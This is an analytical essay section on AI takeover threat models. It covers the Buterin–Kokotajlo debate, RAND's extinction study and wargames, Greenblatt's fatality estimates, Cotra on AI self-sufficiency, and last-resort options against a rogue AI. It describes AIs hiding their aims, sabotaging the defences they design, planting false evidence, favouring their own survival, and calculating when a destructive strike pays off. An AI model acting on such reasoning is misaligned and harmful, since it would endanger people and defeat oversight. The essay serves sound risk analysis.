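Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, made the most detailed case that defenders could keep up. Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, accepted most of the story's assumptions for the sake of argument. He objected that the leading AI gains almost unlimited power while everyone else's defences barely change, even though medicine in the story has cured most diseases by 2029. He argued that if the best AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-best can put air filters and sensors in buildings.

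For the final attack, he estimated that better ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4. Sensors that immediately alert people who are infected might cut it by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by 1.5. Multiplied together, these make a factor of 18. Each person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so even measles would stop spreading. Devices that read the genetic sequence of every virus in the air could also detect a quiet epidemic before anyone triggered it.

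These factors are rough guesses, and multiplying them assumes that almost everyone has all three protections. But Buterin was aiming for less than complete safety. An AI already in a comfortable position might not risk an attack that would probably fail at least in part. NSDD-32's defenders made the same argument about nuclear forces that could last for weeks.

Buterin named three conditions for this defence to work:

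- Local authorities run physical security, and the hostile AI does not control all of them.
- The hostile AI cannot hack every country's defences at once. Buterin thinks software security will eventually favour defenders, because developers can use AI to find the flaws in their code before they release it.
- People still want to defend themselves. An AI that could persuade the public that there was no danger would not need to defeat any filters. Buterin would give people, or at least officials, an AI of their own to check what they are told.

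Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the story, replied on the forum LessWrong in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025). He agreed that a rival with a trustworthy superintelligence could defeat any particular attack if it prepared in time, but he doubted that such a rival would exist. In the race ending, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so the defenders' systems are misaligned too. He also thought that a rival six months behind would probably lose, and that making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than three months.

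The misaligned AI might also be designing the defences. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, pointed out that it could leave out the defence that would stop it, or build a poor version. Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI might advance, replied that a company could ask human experts for their own list of the fifty best defences. If the AI kept missing good ideas, that would be evidence against it. Kokotajlo expected the company to explain the gaps away, since experts often disagree about priorities. Davidson's check would take little effort, but someone would have to be suspicious enough of the AI to run it.

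The participants also disagreed about what several misaligned systems would do. Lukas Finnveden expected them to join forces and divide what they gained. Another participant suggested that one system might do better by helping humans against the others in return for, say, 80% of all future resources. But humans would have no way to make a superintelligence keep its promise, and Finnveden doubted that humanity would credibly offer so much.

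Kokotajlo acknowledged that the story was simplified. He thought real events would be a lot less clean, perhaps "a messy war" instead of a single biological strike, and said he and his co-authors had been under pressure to keep things simple and short. He still thought humanity's position would be grim, because the AI would be more skilled and also have the stronger hand. The clean ending is therefore partly a result of how the story was told, and Kokotajlo's main prediction is that humans would lose, whether quickly or not.

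### Surviving the first attempt

People who hold the sudden-takeover view argue that defeating one hostile AI proves little beyond a society's ability to beat an AI of that strength, because the next system may be much stronger. Their claim that humans get only one try refers to the first AI that is confident of outmanoeuvring everyone, so earlier fights with weaker systems do not count as tries.

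This is logically right, but a failed attack would change what people do. Some critics of Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a war with an AI would give governments the clear evidence they now lack and might persuade them to stop development for good. Yudkowsky doubts that disasters have this effect. In the discussion with Kokotajlo, he noted that even COVID-19 did not lead governments to shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous, or to invest massively in defences.

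Suppose developers build an AI that could plausibly win a war against humanity, and it does nothing hostile. It and its successors may be harmless. It may also be hiding its aims until it is stronger, or it may be harmless itself while a slightly more capable version would not be. Yudkowsky and Soares take the last two possibilities most seriously. A critic who thinks that AI systems, like governments, would sometimes attack too soon can be more reassured by a long peace, because hostile systems would be unlikely to have all waited.

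Defeating a weak AI gives people time, as Kahn hoped civil defence would. How much that helps depends on whether they use the time to stop or control the stronger AI.

### Do researchers lean towards sudden takeover?

Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett ran the *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* in August 2020. They invited 135 researchers, who worked independently or at AI safety and governance organisations, and 56% replied. The median answers rated sudden takeover about as likely as four other scenarios.

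Respondents disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. For sudden takeover by a single AI, a quarter of respondents gave 5% or less and a quarter gave 20% or more. Every scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent. Three of the five scenarios involved misaligned AI taking control of the future, and the median respondent gave those three a combined 50%.

Clarke and his colleagues cautioned against reading too much into the finding that 69% had become less worried about sudden takeover. Some respondents may have decided only that another catastrophe would probably come first. One respondent was unsure whether to include disasters that a well-behaved AI could have prevented, such as nuclear war. The organisers said they would do many things differently if they ran the survey again.

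Most other surveys have asked how likely an AI catastrophe is, but not how it would happen. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares some early ones. In a survey from 2012 to 2014, specialists in speculative fields such as the philosophy of AI gave about a 20% chance of existential catastrophe, and technical researchers gave about 7%. These figures don't show whether either group expected a sudden takeover.

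People who worry about AI may also be more likely to answer surveys about it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich doubted that most respondents to such surveys had analyzed the risks carefully. This criticism applies less to the 2020 survey, because its respondents worked on AI risk for a living, but that also makes them less representative of the wider field.

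On this evidence, specialists did not lean towards sudden takeover. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has also begun to move away from a race with one dominant company. In its 2026 scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, the leading company has two strong rivals only a month behind, because the real race at the start of 2026 looked closer than the group had imagined.

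### What faster progress changes

The 2020 answers also predate most of the evidence about how fast AI is improving. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the numerical predictions in *AI 2027* with actual progress and found that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this estimate to about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that its authors' forecasts had barely changed.

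That ended in November, with *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues worked out that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level reached five months later in the *AI 2027* scenario. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance.

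They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Several simple extrapolations support the first forecast, giving dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. But they depend partly on the same recent data, some of which AI companies reported about their own staff. Lifland and colleagues wrote quickly, allowed for errors in the modelling, and could not determine why their earlier model had been so wrong. The direction of the change is better supported than the exact dates.

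Faster progress makes a sudden takeover more likely, partly because it makes any given lead worth more. Bostrom noted that a fast rise in AI capability makes it easier for one project to leave the others behind. At 1.7 times the historical pace, a six-month lead is worth about ten months of research at the old rate. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 makes algorithms improve about 50 times as fast, with the Chinese project two months behind. If the leader kept up that pace for two months, its lead would be worth more than eight years of research at the old rate. At the same pace, even the one-month gap in the newer scenario would be worth about four years.

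Faster progress also shortens the period in which an AI is dangerous enough to notice but too weak to win. In the calculation above, raising the monthly growth in the AI's chance of success from 10% to 50% cut the wait from 47 months to 11. People would have fewer months to catch the AI and would probably see fewer failed attempts by weaker systems.

Defences, meanwhile, take time to build because installing filters and sensors in millions of buildings depends on factories, installers and budgets, which research does not speed up by the same factor. Buterin said his arguments become more convincing the longer it takes to build superhuman AI, and Kokotajlo agreed. The November forecast therefore weakens Buterin's case by a standard both men accept.

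The attacker also has to build things in the physical world. Davidson argued that a rival six months behind might still be in time, because both a takeover and the defences against it would take years of construction. *AI 2027* partly supports him. In its scenario, research advances by a year every week in September 2027, but the AI still needs until mid-2030 to build the robots and factories that let it do without people.

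## Whether an AI could finish off humanity and keep itself running

The AI in *AI 2027* waits until its robots are ready because, before then, it depends on people to keep its power on and its factories running. Most takeover stories leave out this dependence. Killing everyone would also be harder than these stories tend to suggest, because people live almost everywhere and a few thousand survivors might be enough to save the species.

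RAND, where Kahn once estimated how many Americans would survive a nuclear war, studied the problem in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist, Emily Lathrop, an engineer, and Alvin Moon, a mathematician, wrote the paper.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

Vermeer described the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely scattered, and then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They did not count a collapse of civilisation as extinction, however many people died.

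They examined three threats that people often call existential:

- **Nuclear weapons.** The team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with them. Even if it launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors.
- **Pathogens.** A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. To get down to a few thousand, it would have to spare fewer than one person in a million. The team thought that engineered pathogens might come close, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had cut themselves off. They could neither show that this was a likely route to extinction nor rule it out.
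- **Greenhouse gases.** Ordinary climate change would not be enough, since people could move towards the poles. But industry can make gases far more powerful than carbon dioxide, and enough of them would leave nowhere on Earth habitable. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the study at length, the team called this a "true extinction threat" but could not see clearly what part AI would play in it.

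The third finding comes close to refuting the hypothesis, as the team acknowledged. Vermeer still concluded that it would be very hard for an AI to kill everyone. The two statements are compatible because a single workable scenario would refute the claim that none exists, even if that scenario is very unlikely.

The team studied each threat mainly by itself, much as Kahn's team had studied fallout, ruined cities and mass deaths separately. They recognised that an attacker might combine several methods, so that no single one had to kill nearly everybody, and that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Their results for single threats therefore probably make survival look somewhat easier than it would be.

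In all three scenarios, an AI would need four things:

1. the goal of causing extinction, because the team thought none of the scenarios could happen by accident
2. control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants
3. the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
4. the ability to carry on without people, since it would still have to deal with the survivors after society had collapsed

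The team concluded that an AI lacking any one of these would fail. They thought it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. Vermeer nevertheless opposed shutting down AI development, because people would lose large benefits to avoid a very uncertain danger. He preferred to reduce nuclear stockpiles, restrict the most powerful greenhouse gases and improve pandemic surveillance, which would also help against disasters unrelated to AI.

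### Why critics think extinction is the wrong test

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns about such dangers, replied in June 2025 with *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objected that RAND gave no reason why a future AI would limit itself to three known kinds of threat. To predict the AI's choices, the RAND team had to guess how something much cleverer than themselves would think.

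The Observatory mainly objected that conquerors seldom kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one for every 8,000 inhabitants of the country. An AI that had gained control in a similar way could cause human extinction later, by any method and over any length of time. It might not need much force if it could manipulate the news or hire people.

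The argument is sound as far as the test goes, but Rotterdam is a mixed example. The Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded, and Allied armies drove that army out five years later. The Allies dropped more than a million tons of bombs on Germany, which fought on until they had overrun it. Bombing seems to produce a quick surrender mainly when there are soldiers on the ground to accept it, and an AI would need something to do their work. But an AI that controlled the whole world would not face a liberating army from outside.

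A reader of the reply complained that it did not describe a single strategy that RAND had missed. He argued that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools, and he accused the author of switching the question from extinction to loss of control. The author answered that control makes extinction much easier, because whoever rules a population can order some of its members to build weapons or kill others. This explains why loss of control is relevant to extinction, but it does not provide the missing strategy. The hard part is now gaining control, and the author wrote little in the reply about how an AI would do that.

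*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates three outcomes that people in this dispute conflate: extinction, a collapse that survivors can never reverse, and permanent disempowerment. Each needs its own argument, and evidence that AI could cause a huge disaster does not show that it could cause any of the three.

Public estimates of "doom" rarely make the distinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use the word for literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of control over society. Two people who both give 20% may therefore mean very different outcomes, and RAND's results apply only to extinction. Moon has since modelled gradual disempowerment with Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at RAND. Like Christiano, Boudreaux warns in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that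 there may be no clear moment when humans lose control.

### How many people a takeover would kill

In autumn 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considered how many people would die if misaligned AI systems had already seized effectively all power. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he guessed that about half of all people alive would die on average, and that there was about a 25% chance of extinction within 300 years. He broke these figures down, but called the notes "low-effort" and the topic very speculative.

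| Cause | Chance that it causes extinction | Share of people killed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth that destroys the conditions people need to live | 15% | About 30% |
| The takeover itself, including failed attempts along the way | 5% | About 25%, if industrial growth has not caused extinction |
| AI systems that actively want to kill people or alter them against their will | 4% | Small, with an 8% chance of many deaths |

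RAND's team thought extinction would have to be deliberate, whereas Greenblatt thinks it would most likely be a by-product of something else. They differ mostly because RAND imagined an attacker working in secret in a world that humans still run and monitor. Greenblatt imagined machines that already rule and can build as much as they want, with nobody able to object even if the building boils the oceans.

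Greenblatt's estimate for industrial growth is no higher because he thinks such machines could keep people alive with very little sacrifice. Doing so would probably delay their expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach in space. An AI that cared about humans even slightly might accept that. He put the chance of at least slight concern, or of some outside incentive with the same effect, at about 85%. He then allowed a 20% chance that this would not be enough, for example because AI systems were racing each other or because one was in a great hurry. Together, these estimates give roughly a 70% chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive and that the motive would be enough.

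One commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* thought that Greenblatt had confused caring slightly with being willing to give up a small share of resources. The commenter pointed out that a billionth of the reachable universe could still be a whole galaxy, and that someone who slightly likes apples but much prefers peaches just buys peaches, rather than devoting 1% of the pantry to apples. Greenblatt replied that people often care in a different way, and that even fairly utilitarian people would not kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. His reply shows that such concern is possible. It is much harder to say whether training would produce it in a machine that had gone badly wrong in other respects, and another commenter put the chance of an AI caring even a little at no more than 10–15%.

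Greenblatt thinks a weaker AI would probably kill a larger share of people during a takeover, because it would have more trouble winning otherwise. An overwhelmingly strong AI could take control while killing hardly anyone. A long struggle might therefore give humans a better chance of keeping control but still kill more people than a quick defeat would. Greenblatt also suggested that an AI might spare people because it needed human allies for a while.

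### What an AI would have to do for itself

RAND's fourth requirement is the hardest to meet today. The RAND team wrote that if enough people died in a pandemic, the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down". *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of disagreements about AI risk, includes an optimist's argument that if powerful AI arrives before AI that can maintain itself, an AI that destroyed civilisation would stop running too, and some humans would outlast it.

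Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, defined the point at which this protection ends. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if it could go on making copies of itself indefinitely after every human had suddenly dropped dead. The definition covers the chips, the industry that makes and powers them, and the robots that maintain that industry. As she explained in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, the machines would have to do several things:

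- repair power stations, cables, buildings and chips as they wear out
- mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch those into new chips
- build new data centres and find new sources of energy
- cope with surprises, including shortages, pollution from their own factories and solar storms

This is Winter's condition for a viable economy, without the need to feed workers. A store of spare chips might last for years, but a power station needs fuel and attention every day, so the machines could lose the race to restore power production long before they ran short of chips.

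Near-complete automation would not be enough. Suppose making chips takes 1,000 different jobs and robots can do 990 of them. If nobody does the other ten, production stops. Production also stopped in Wright and Smith's economic model until they let factories do without some inputs, so much would depend on how well the AI could improvise.

Self-sufficiency also depends on what people have built. An AI might know how to run a power station with robots and still lose power because the station has no robots. Cotra doesn't expect this gap between know-how and equipment to last long. She thinks AI companies and chip makers will race to automate their own supply chains, and that regulation and habit will delay them by no more than a couple of years once the technology works.

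### How soon it could happen

Cotra debated Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered robots and self-driving cars for years, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* in the magazine Asterisk. In January 2026, Cotra thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, and he saw a 10 or 20% chance that it would never happen. They disagreed on three main points.

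Lee doubts that today's robots have good enough bodies. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can apply just the right force, and a human body works for decades and heals itself. A robot whose elbow motor fails after a week is of little use. Cotra suspects the main obstacle is the robots' intelligence, as she thinks it was for self-driving cars.

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because they would lack knowledge that nobody has written down. Cotra replied that companies will train AI to do these jobs because the work is so valuable, and that a very capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

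Cotra also thinks it possible that superhuman AI could do without humanoid robots by designing tiny self-copying machines modelled on living cells. Lee agrees that sufficiently clever AI would probably find some alternative, but he thinks it might take decades.

Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would change his mind. Sales rose very fast in 2026, though estimates of the total differ. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports counts for the first half of the year ranging from 19,100 worldwide to more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. One research firm counted more than 22,000, almost four times as many as a year earlier. The market research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, an increase of 432% (Koetsier, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*). The head of a Chinese industry body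 gave a figure of more than 40,000 (Liao, 2026, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*).

Lee thought it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion working robots. If output started at about 50,000 robots in 2026 and doubled every year, the total built would reach 100 million by the end of 2036. If output quadrupled every year, as it nearly did by one of these counts, the total would pass 100 million in 2032. Both projections assume that no robot ever breaks, which Lee doubts. They also count a robot on a trial factory line, where Liao found leading makers using theirs, as equal to a human worker.

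The sales figures therefore support Cotra on how fast production can grow, but they don't settle whether the robots can do the work. The recent acceleration in AI research also supports her if she is right that intelligence is the bottleneck, but it is less relevant to physical problems such as wear on a robot's elbow joint.

### When killing people would hurt the AI

Full self-sufficiency is a late milestone, and Cotra thinks earlier ones matter more for policy. She guesses that AI systems now depend on the work of tens of millions of people. She wants researchers to measure this number and track how it falls, because the dangers change as it does.

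| People the AI still needs | What happens to it if most of humanity dies | What it could do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Tens of millions, spread around the world | Its power and chip supply fail | Wait, trade, or gain control of governments while people keep working |
| A few thousand | It can keep running if it protects those few | Coerce or recruit the people it needs |
| None | It keeps running | Whatever suits its goals, as it no longer needs anyone |

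Lee can imagine a middle stage in which people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them exactly what to do with their hands. He thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can replace people entirely, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. He doubts a few thousand people would be enough, because somebody has to be at a particular mine in Chile when the machine there breaks, and somebody else has to climb a telephone pole in another country.

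An AI that needs tens of millions of workers can't credibly threaten to kill everybody, because carrying out the threat would destroy it too. It could threaten one city at a time, as Kahn expected the winning side in a nuclear war to do. The workers would have some power, since they could refuse to work or damage what they repair. But they would depend on the same electricity as the AI and would go hungry if the power failed. This standoff could last for months or years, and both sides would have reasons to keep industry going.

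A simple calculation shows when an AI would gain by a destructive strike instead. Let p be the chance that the strike ends human resistance, and s the chance that the machines could then keep themselves running. Let q be the chance that a slower takeover, which keeps industry intact, succeeds. If the AI wants lasting control, the strike is the better plan when

p × s > q.

If p is 60% and q is 30%, the strike is worthwhile only if s is above 50%, so an AI that depends heavily on people will choose the slower plan. As factories and power stations become more automated, s rises and the AI loses its reason to hold back. Dependence also restrains the AI only while the slower plan has a reasonable chance of success. If its developers are about to replace it and q falls to 5%, the strike becomes the better plan once s passes about 8%, even though the AI would very probably destroy itself.

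A strike that came too early could lead to something like a broken-backed war, with isolated groups of people trying to restore food and power while the AI tried to keep a shrinking number of data centres running with too few robots. If the AI could not keep itself running, it could not carry out the follow-up attacks RAND discusses and finish off the survivors.

All this assumes that the AI wants to survive and understands what it depends on. An AI that did not care about surviving, or that overestimated its robots, might attack anyway. Cotra also thinks AI systems could rule the world while people still did essential physical work for them. AI's dependence on people therefore protects better against extinction than against loss of control.

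Robots that free an AI from needing people would also leave people less able to manage without robots. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (2025), Vermeer, Bonds and two RAND colleagues warned that millions of robots might be one software update away from serving an enemy, whether a hostile state or a misaligned AI. They added that if robots had taken over much of the repair work by then, there might be too few trained people left to restore services.

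Vermeer and colleagues at RAND recommended designing robots for particular tasks and banning the most dangerous combinations of abilities. Their main aim was to limit the damage from hijacked machines, but these limits would also keep people in some jobs for longer. Lee expects the market to move partly in this direction on its own, with specialised machines doing 95 to 99% of a job and a person doing the rest. The RAND researchers conceded that restrictions could put a country's industry at a disadvantage, and China already makes nearly all of the world's humanoid robots.

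## A simulated government response to a rogue AI, and the options for stopping one

As long as an AI needs people to keep its power on, a government may still be able to act after an attack has begun. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of Robot Insurgency, a RAND exercise that explored how American officials might respond. In the exercise, a huge cyberattack turns out to be the work of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that have escaped human control.

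### Two meetings, a week apart

Each run lasted two hours. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The RAND team set the scenario in the near future and told players to assume that technology and world politics had barely changed.

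At the first meeting, the players hear that an attack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players have to advise the president on how to respond and how to prevent another attack.

A week later in the story, the players learn that AI agents carried out the attack by themselves. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals. The players then have to advise the president again.

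### Why it mattered who had done it

In every run, players at the first meeting argued about the culprit, because each answer pointed to a different policy.

| Suspected attacker | What the players wanted to do | China's part |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and head off Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
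| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly, before the agents spread | Essential partner |

A government would struggle to mobilise against China while asking for its help with a worldwide quarantine. The players also leaned towards more aggressive action when they could not tell whether further attacks were coming. So officials may feel the most pressure to retaliate in the first days, when they know least about the attacker. An AI that wanted more time would gain a lot by planting false evidence that China was responsible.

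Some measures made sense whoever was responsible for the attack. The players wanted to strengthen the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, cut off data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

### What the players thought they could not do

Many players said that if a rogue AI was responsible, an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so far. They wanted to switch off infected machines but doubted that the government could. Because they did not know which robots, vehicles and control systems were most vulnerable, they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors to decide which infrastructure to unplug. Any shutdown would also need the cooperation of the companies that make and run the machines, some of them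 abroad. Some players thought the off switches would have to be physical, in case the AI had compromised the machines' software.

In all four runs, the players wanted to attack the agents but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Players in one run pointed out that the agents had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so officials could not rely on the networks they would need to organise a response.

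They also disagreed about what the public should do. Some wanted civilians to help, as in civil defence, perhaps even by destroying machines that might be dangerous. Others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed to get through the crisis.

The players gave priority to three capabilities that the government would need before such a crisis:

- the ability to analyse an unfamiliar AI quickly, trace an attack to its source and devise countermeasures, probably with help from AI companies, which employ most of the experts
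- infrastructure that can survive the attack, with secure communications and backup systems
- a detailed plan for finding compromised machines, tracking them and shutting them down

Players in every run also wanted a back channel to Beijing, set up in advance.

### How much the designers decided

Much of the players' pessimism came from the scenario. RAND's team had decided beforehand that the agents would have spread around the world by the second meeting, whatever the players recommended at the first. The players would presumably have been more hopeful if the agents had reached only three data centres. The Harmon committee of 1949 similarly fixed part of its answer in advance by assuming that every bomb would reach its target.

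Nobody played the AI, so nobody worked out how it would respond to the players' moves. The exercise ended with the second meeting, about a week into the crisis, so it cannot show whether the country would have lasted a month. The players also didn't have to carry out their advice, and could recommend a shutdown without finding out how many hospitals it would close.

The exercise is more useful for finding gaps. A government that does not know which machines to unplug has a problem whether it faces a strong AI, a weak one or human hackers. RAND's Rich Girven describes the aim of the series as "not prediction but preparedness". Smith and colleagues suggest rerunning the scenario with players who start with some of the capabilities the first groups asked for, such as a way to trace the attack quickly. That would better test whether those capabilities change what officials decide.

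### Other exercises, and one with a longer clock

RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations of disruption by advanced AI, but a hostile AI is only one of the dangers they cover. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), another report in the same series, describes ten runs with 119 participants in which the accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic.

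In table-top exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, senior officials dealt with criminals who were using a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that the officials lost response time debating whether they faced a national crisis at all, and wanted governments to agree on thresholds for one in advance. In the second half, a rival model appeared with the same abilities and few safeguards. Anyone could download it, so no central owner could withdraw it, and the government's leverage over the first developer was of little use.

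*Responding to the Unknown*, from the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), describes a simulation closer to RAND's scenario. It began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company. Signs of foreign interference followed, which raises the same difficulty over who is to blame. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that AI companies have been making "day after" plans of their own, but for a revolt by people rather than by AI.

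The AI Futures Project's exercise covers much more time. It follows the pace of progress in the group's *AI 2027* scenario, with each half-hour round representing a few months. Someone also plays the AI. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler recalls rolling dice to determine the AI's values, which produced an AI that was not evil but would choose its own survival over the good of humanity. Adler noted that the exercise is limited because any plan a human player makes is probably worse than a superintelligence's would be.

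The outcomes of this exercise depend heavily on politics before any fighting starts. A participant in two other runs said the humans won easily in one, where a cautious American government led a pause in AI development. In the other, China was the cautious power but could not get the United States to agree, and the AIs won easily. Conventional missiles in that run destroyed data centres that held much of the world's computing power. Taiwan's chip factories then mattered even more, because each month's output was a larger share of what was left.

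One would expect that kind of development in a protracted struggle, and a one-week exercise would have missed it. But the AIs in that run gained much of their influence by advising powerful people, and the participant was unsure that real systems would be so persuasive. A round that covers months in half an hour also leaves little time for the details that decided the outcome in the economists' models, such as how soon trucks would have fuel.

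### Three last resorts

Michael Vermeer, who had worked on both *Robot Insurgency* and RAND's extinction study, examined some of the more desperate ideas for stopping an AI. According to Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), he had noticed that people proposed wild options without considering whether they would work or whether they would create as many problems as they solved.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) evaluates three options that might have worldwide effects and that the United States might be able to carry out alone at short notice. It assumes an extreme case in which the AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. The AI might also be able to keep running without human maintainers. The paper leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, and attempts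 to deter or bargain with the AI.

#### An electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear weapon exploding at high altitude produces an electromagnetic pulse. Wires on the ground pick up the pulse like aerials, and the sudden voltage can burn out the electronics attached to them. In 1962 an American test high above the Pacific put out street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 km away.

Longer wires collect more energy from an electromagnetic pulse, so devices on very long cables are the most vulnerable. Data centres may be better protected. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the strength of the field inside to a tenth, and many modern electronic devices have some protection against static discharge, which also helps against the pulse. Vermeer thinks nobody can know how much damage a pulse would do to real equipment without setting one off.

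One explosion can affect more than a million square kilometres, but the field is close to full strength over only about 100,000. Covering the mainland United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Pauses of unknown length would be needed between explosions for the atmosphere to recover.

For people on the ground, the worst result would probably be losing electricity, and with it much of their communications and computing. Other nuclear powers might also retaliate, because without advance warning and credible proof of intent, the operation would look like a first strike. Vermeer concluded that a pulse may not be a viable option.

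#### Shutting down the internet

An AI that spreads and coordinates its copies over the internet would lose some of that ability if the internet stopped. This is a form of containment, which means denying an out-of-control AI the computers, networks or power it needs to operate or spread. Vermeer considered three ways to do it:

- **Routing.** Networks constantly tell one another which addresses they can reach. If the large companies that run the internet's backbone all withdrew this information, most of the internet would become unreachable. But many of these companies are outside the United States, and automatic monitoring might reverse the change.
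- **Names.** The domain name system translates the names of websites into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States, so this might be easier to arrange. Most lookups would probably fail after about a day, once stored copies had expired. A capable AI could simply use the numerical addresses.
- **Physical connections.** Engineers could disconnect the exchanges where networks meet and the stations where undersea cables come ashore. There are more than 1,000 exchanges, but disabling the 10 or 20 biggest, along with key groups of cables, would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites, private cables and connections within countries would still work.

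All three would disrupt payments, emergency services, traffic control, industry and the armed forces. The number of people harmed would depend on which services failed, for how long, and how well society had prepared. A shutdown would not remove the AI from machines it already controlled. People would have to do that themselves, and organise the work without the internet.

#### AI against AI

The last option is to release specialised AI. Vermeer describes two types. The first, "digital vermin", is an idea from his RAND colleague Edward Geist. These programs would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. They would have to keep changing to survive its countermeasures. Ideally they would include an off switch for use after the crisis, but the rogue AI might find and use it first.

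A "hunter/killer" AI would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. It might need as much independence as the rogue AI to win, and its makers might then lose control of it too. If they restricted it enough to be safe, it might be too weak to win. It would have an important advantage in computing power, because its makers could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power from scattered machines.

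Vermeer thought specialised AI was more likely to work than the other options and probably less destructive, though it remains highly speculative. Its prospects depend on whether the defenders have a capable AI they can trust, the point on which Buterin and Kokotajlo disagreed. Digital vermin require less trust, but they would compete with hospitals and power companies for the same computers.

### Which side would suffer more

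All three options would be pointless if the AI had already won, and reckless if something milder would stop it. Even when neither is true, Vermeer argues that a pulse makes sense only if it would hinder the AI's aims more than it would hinder people's ability to survive and fight back.

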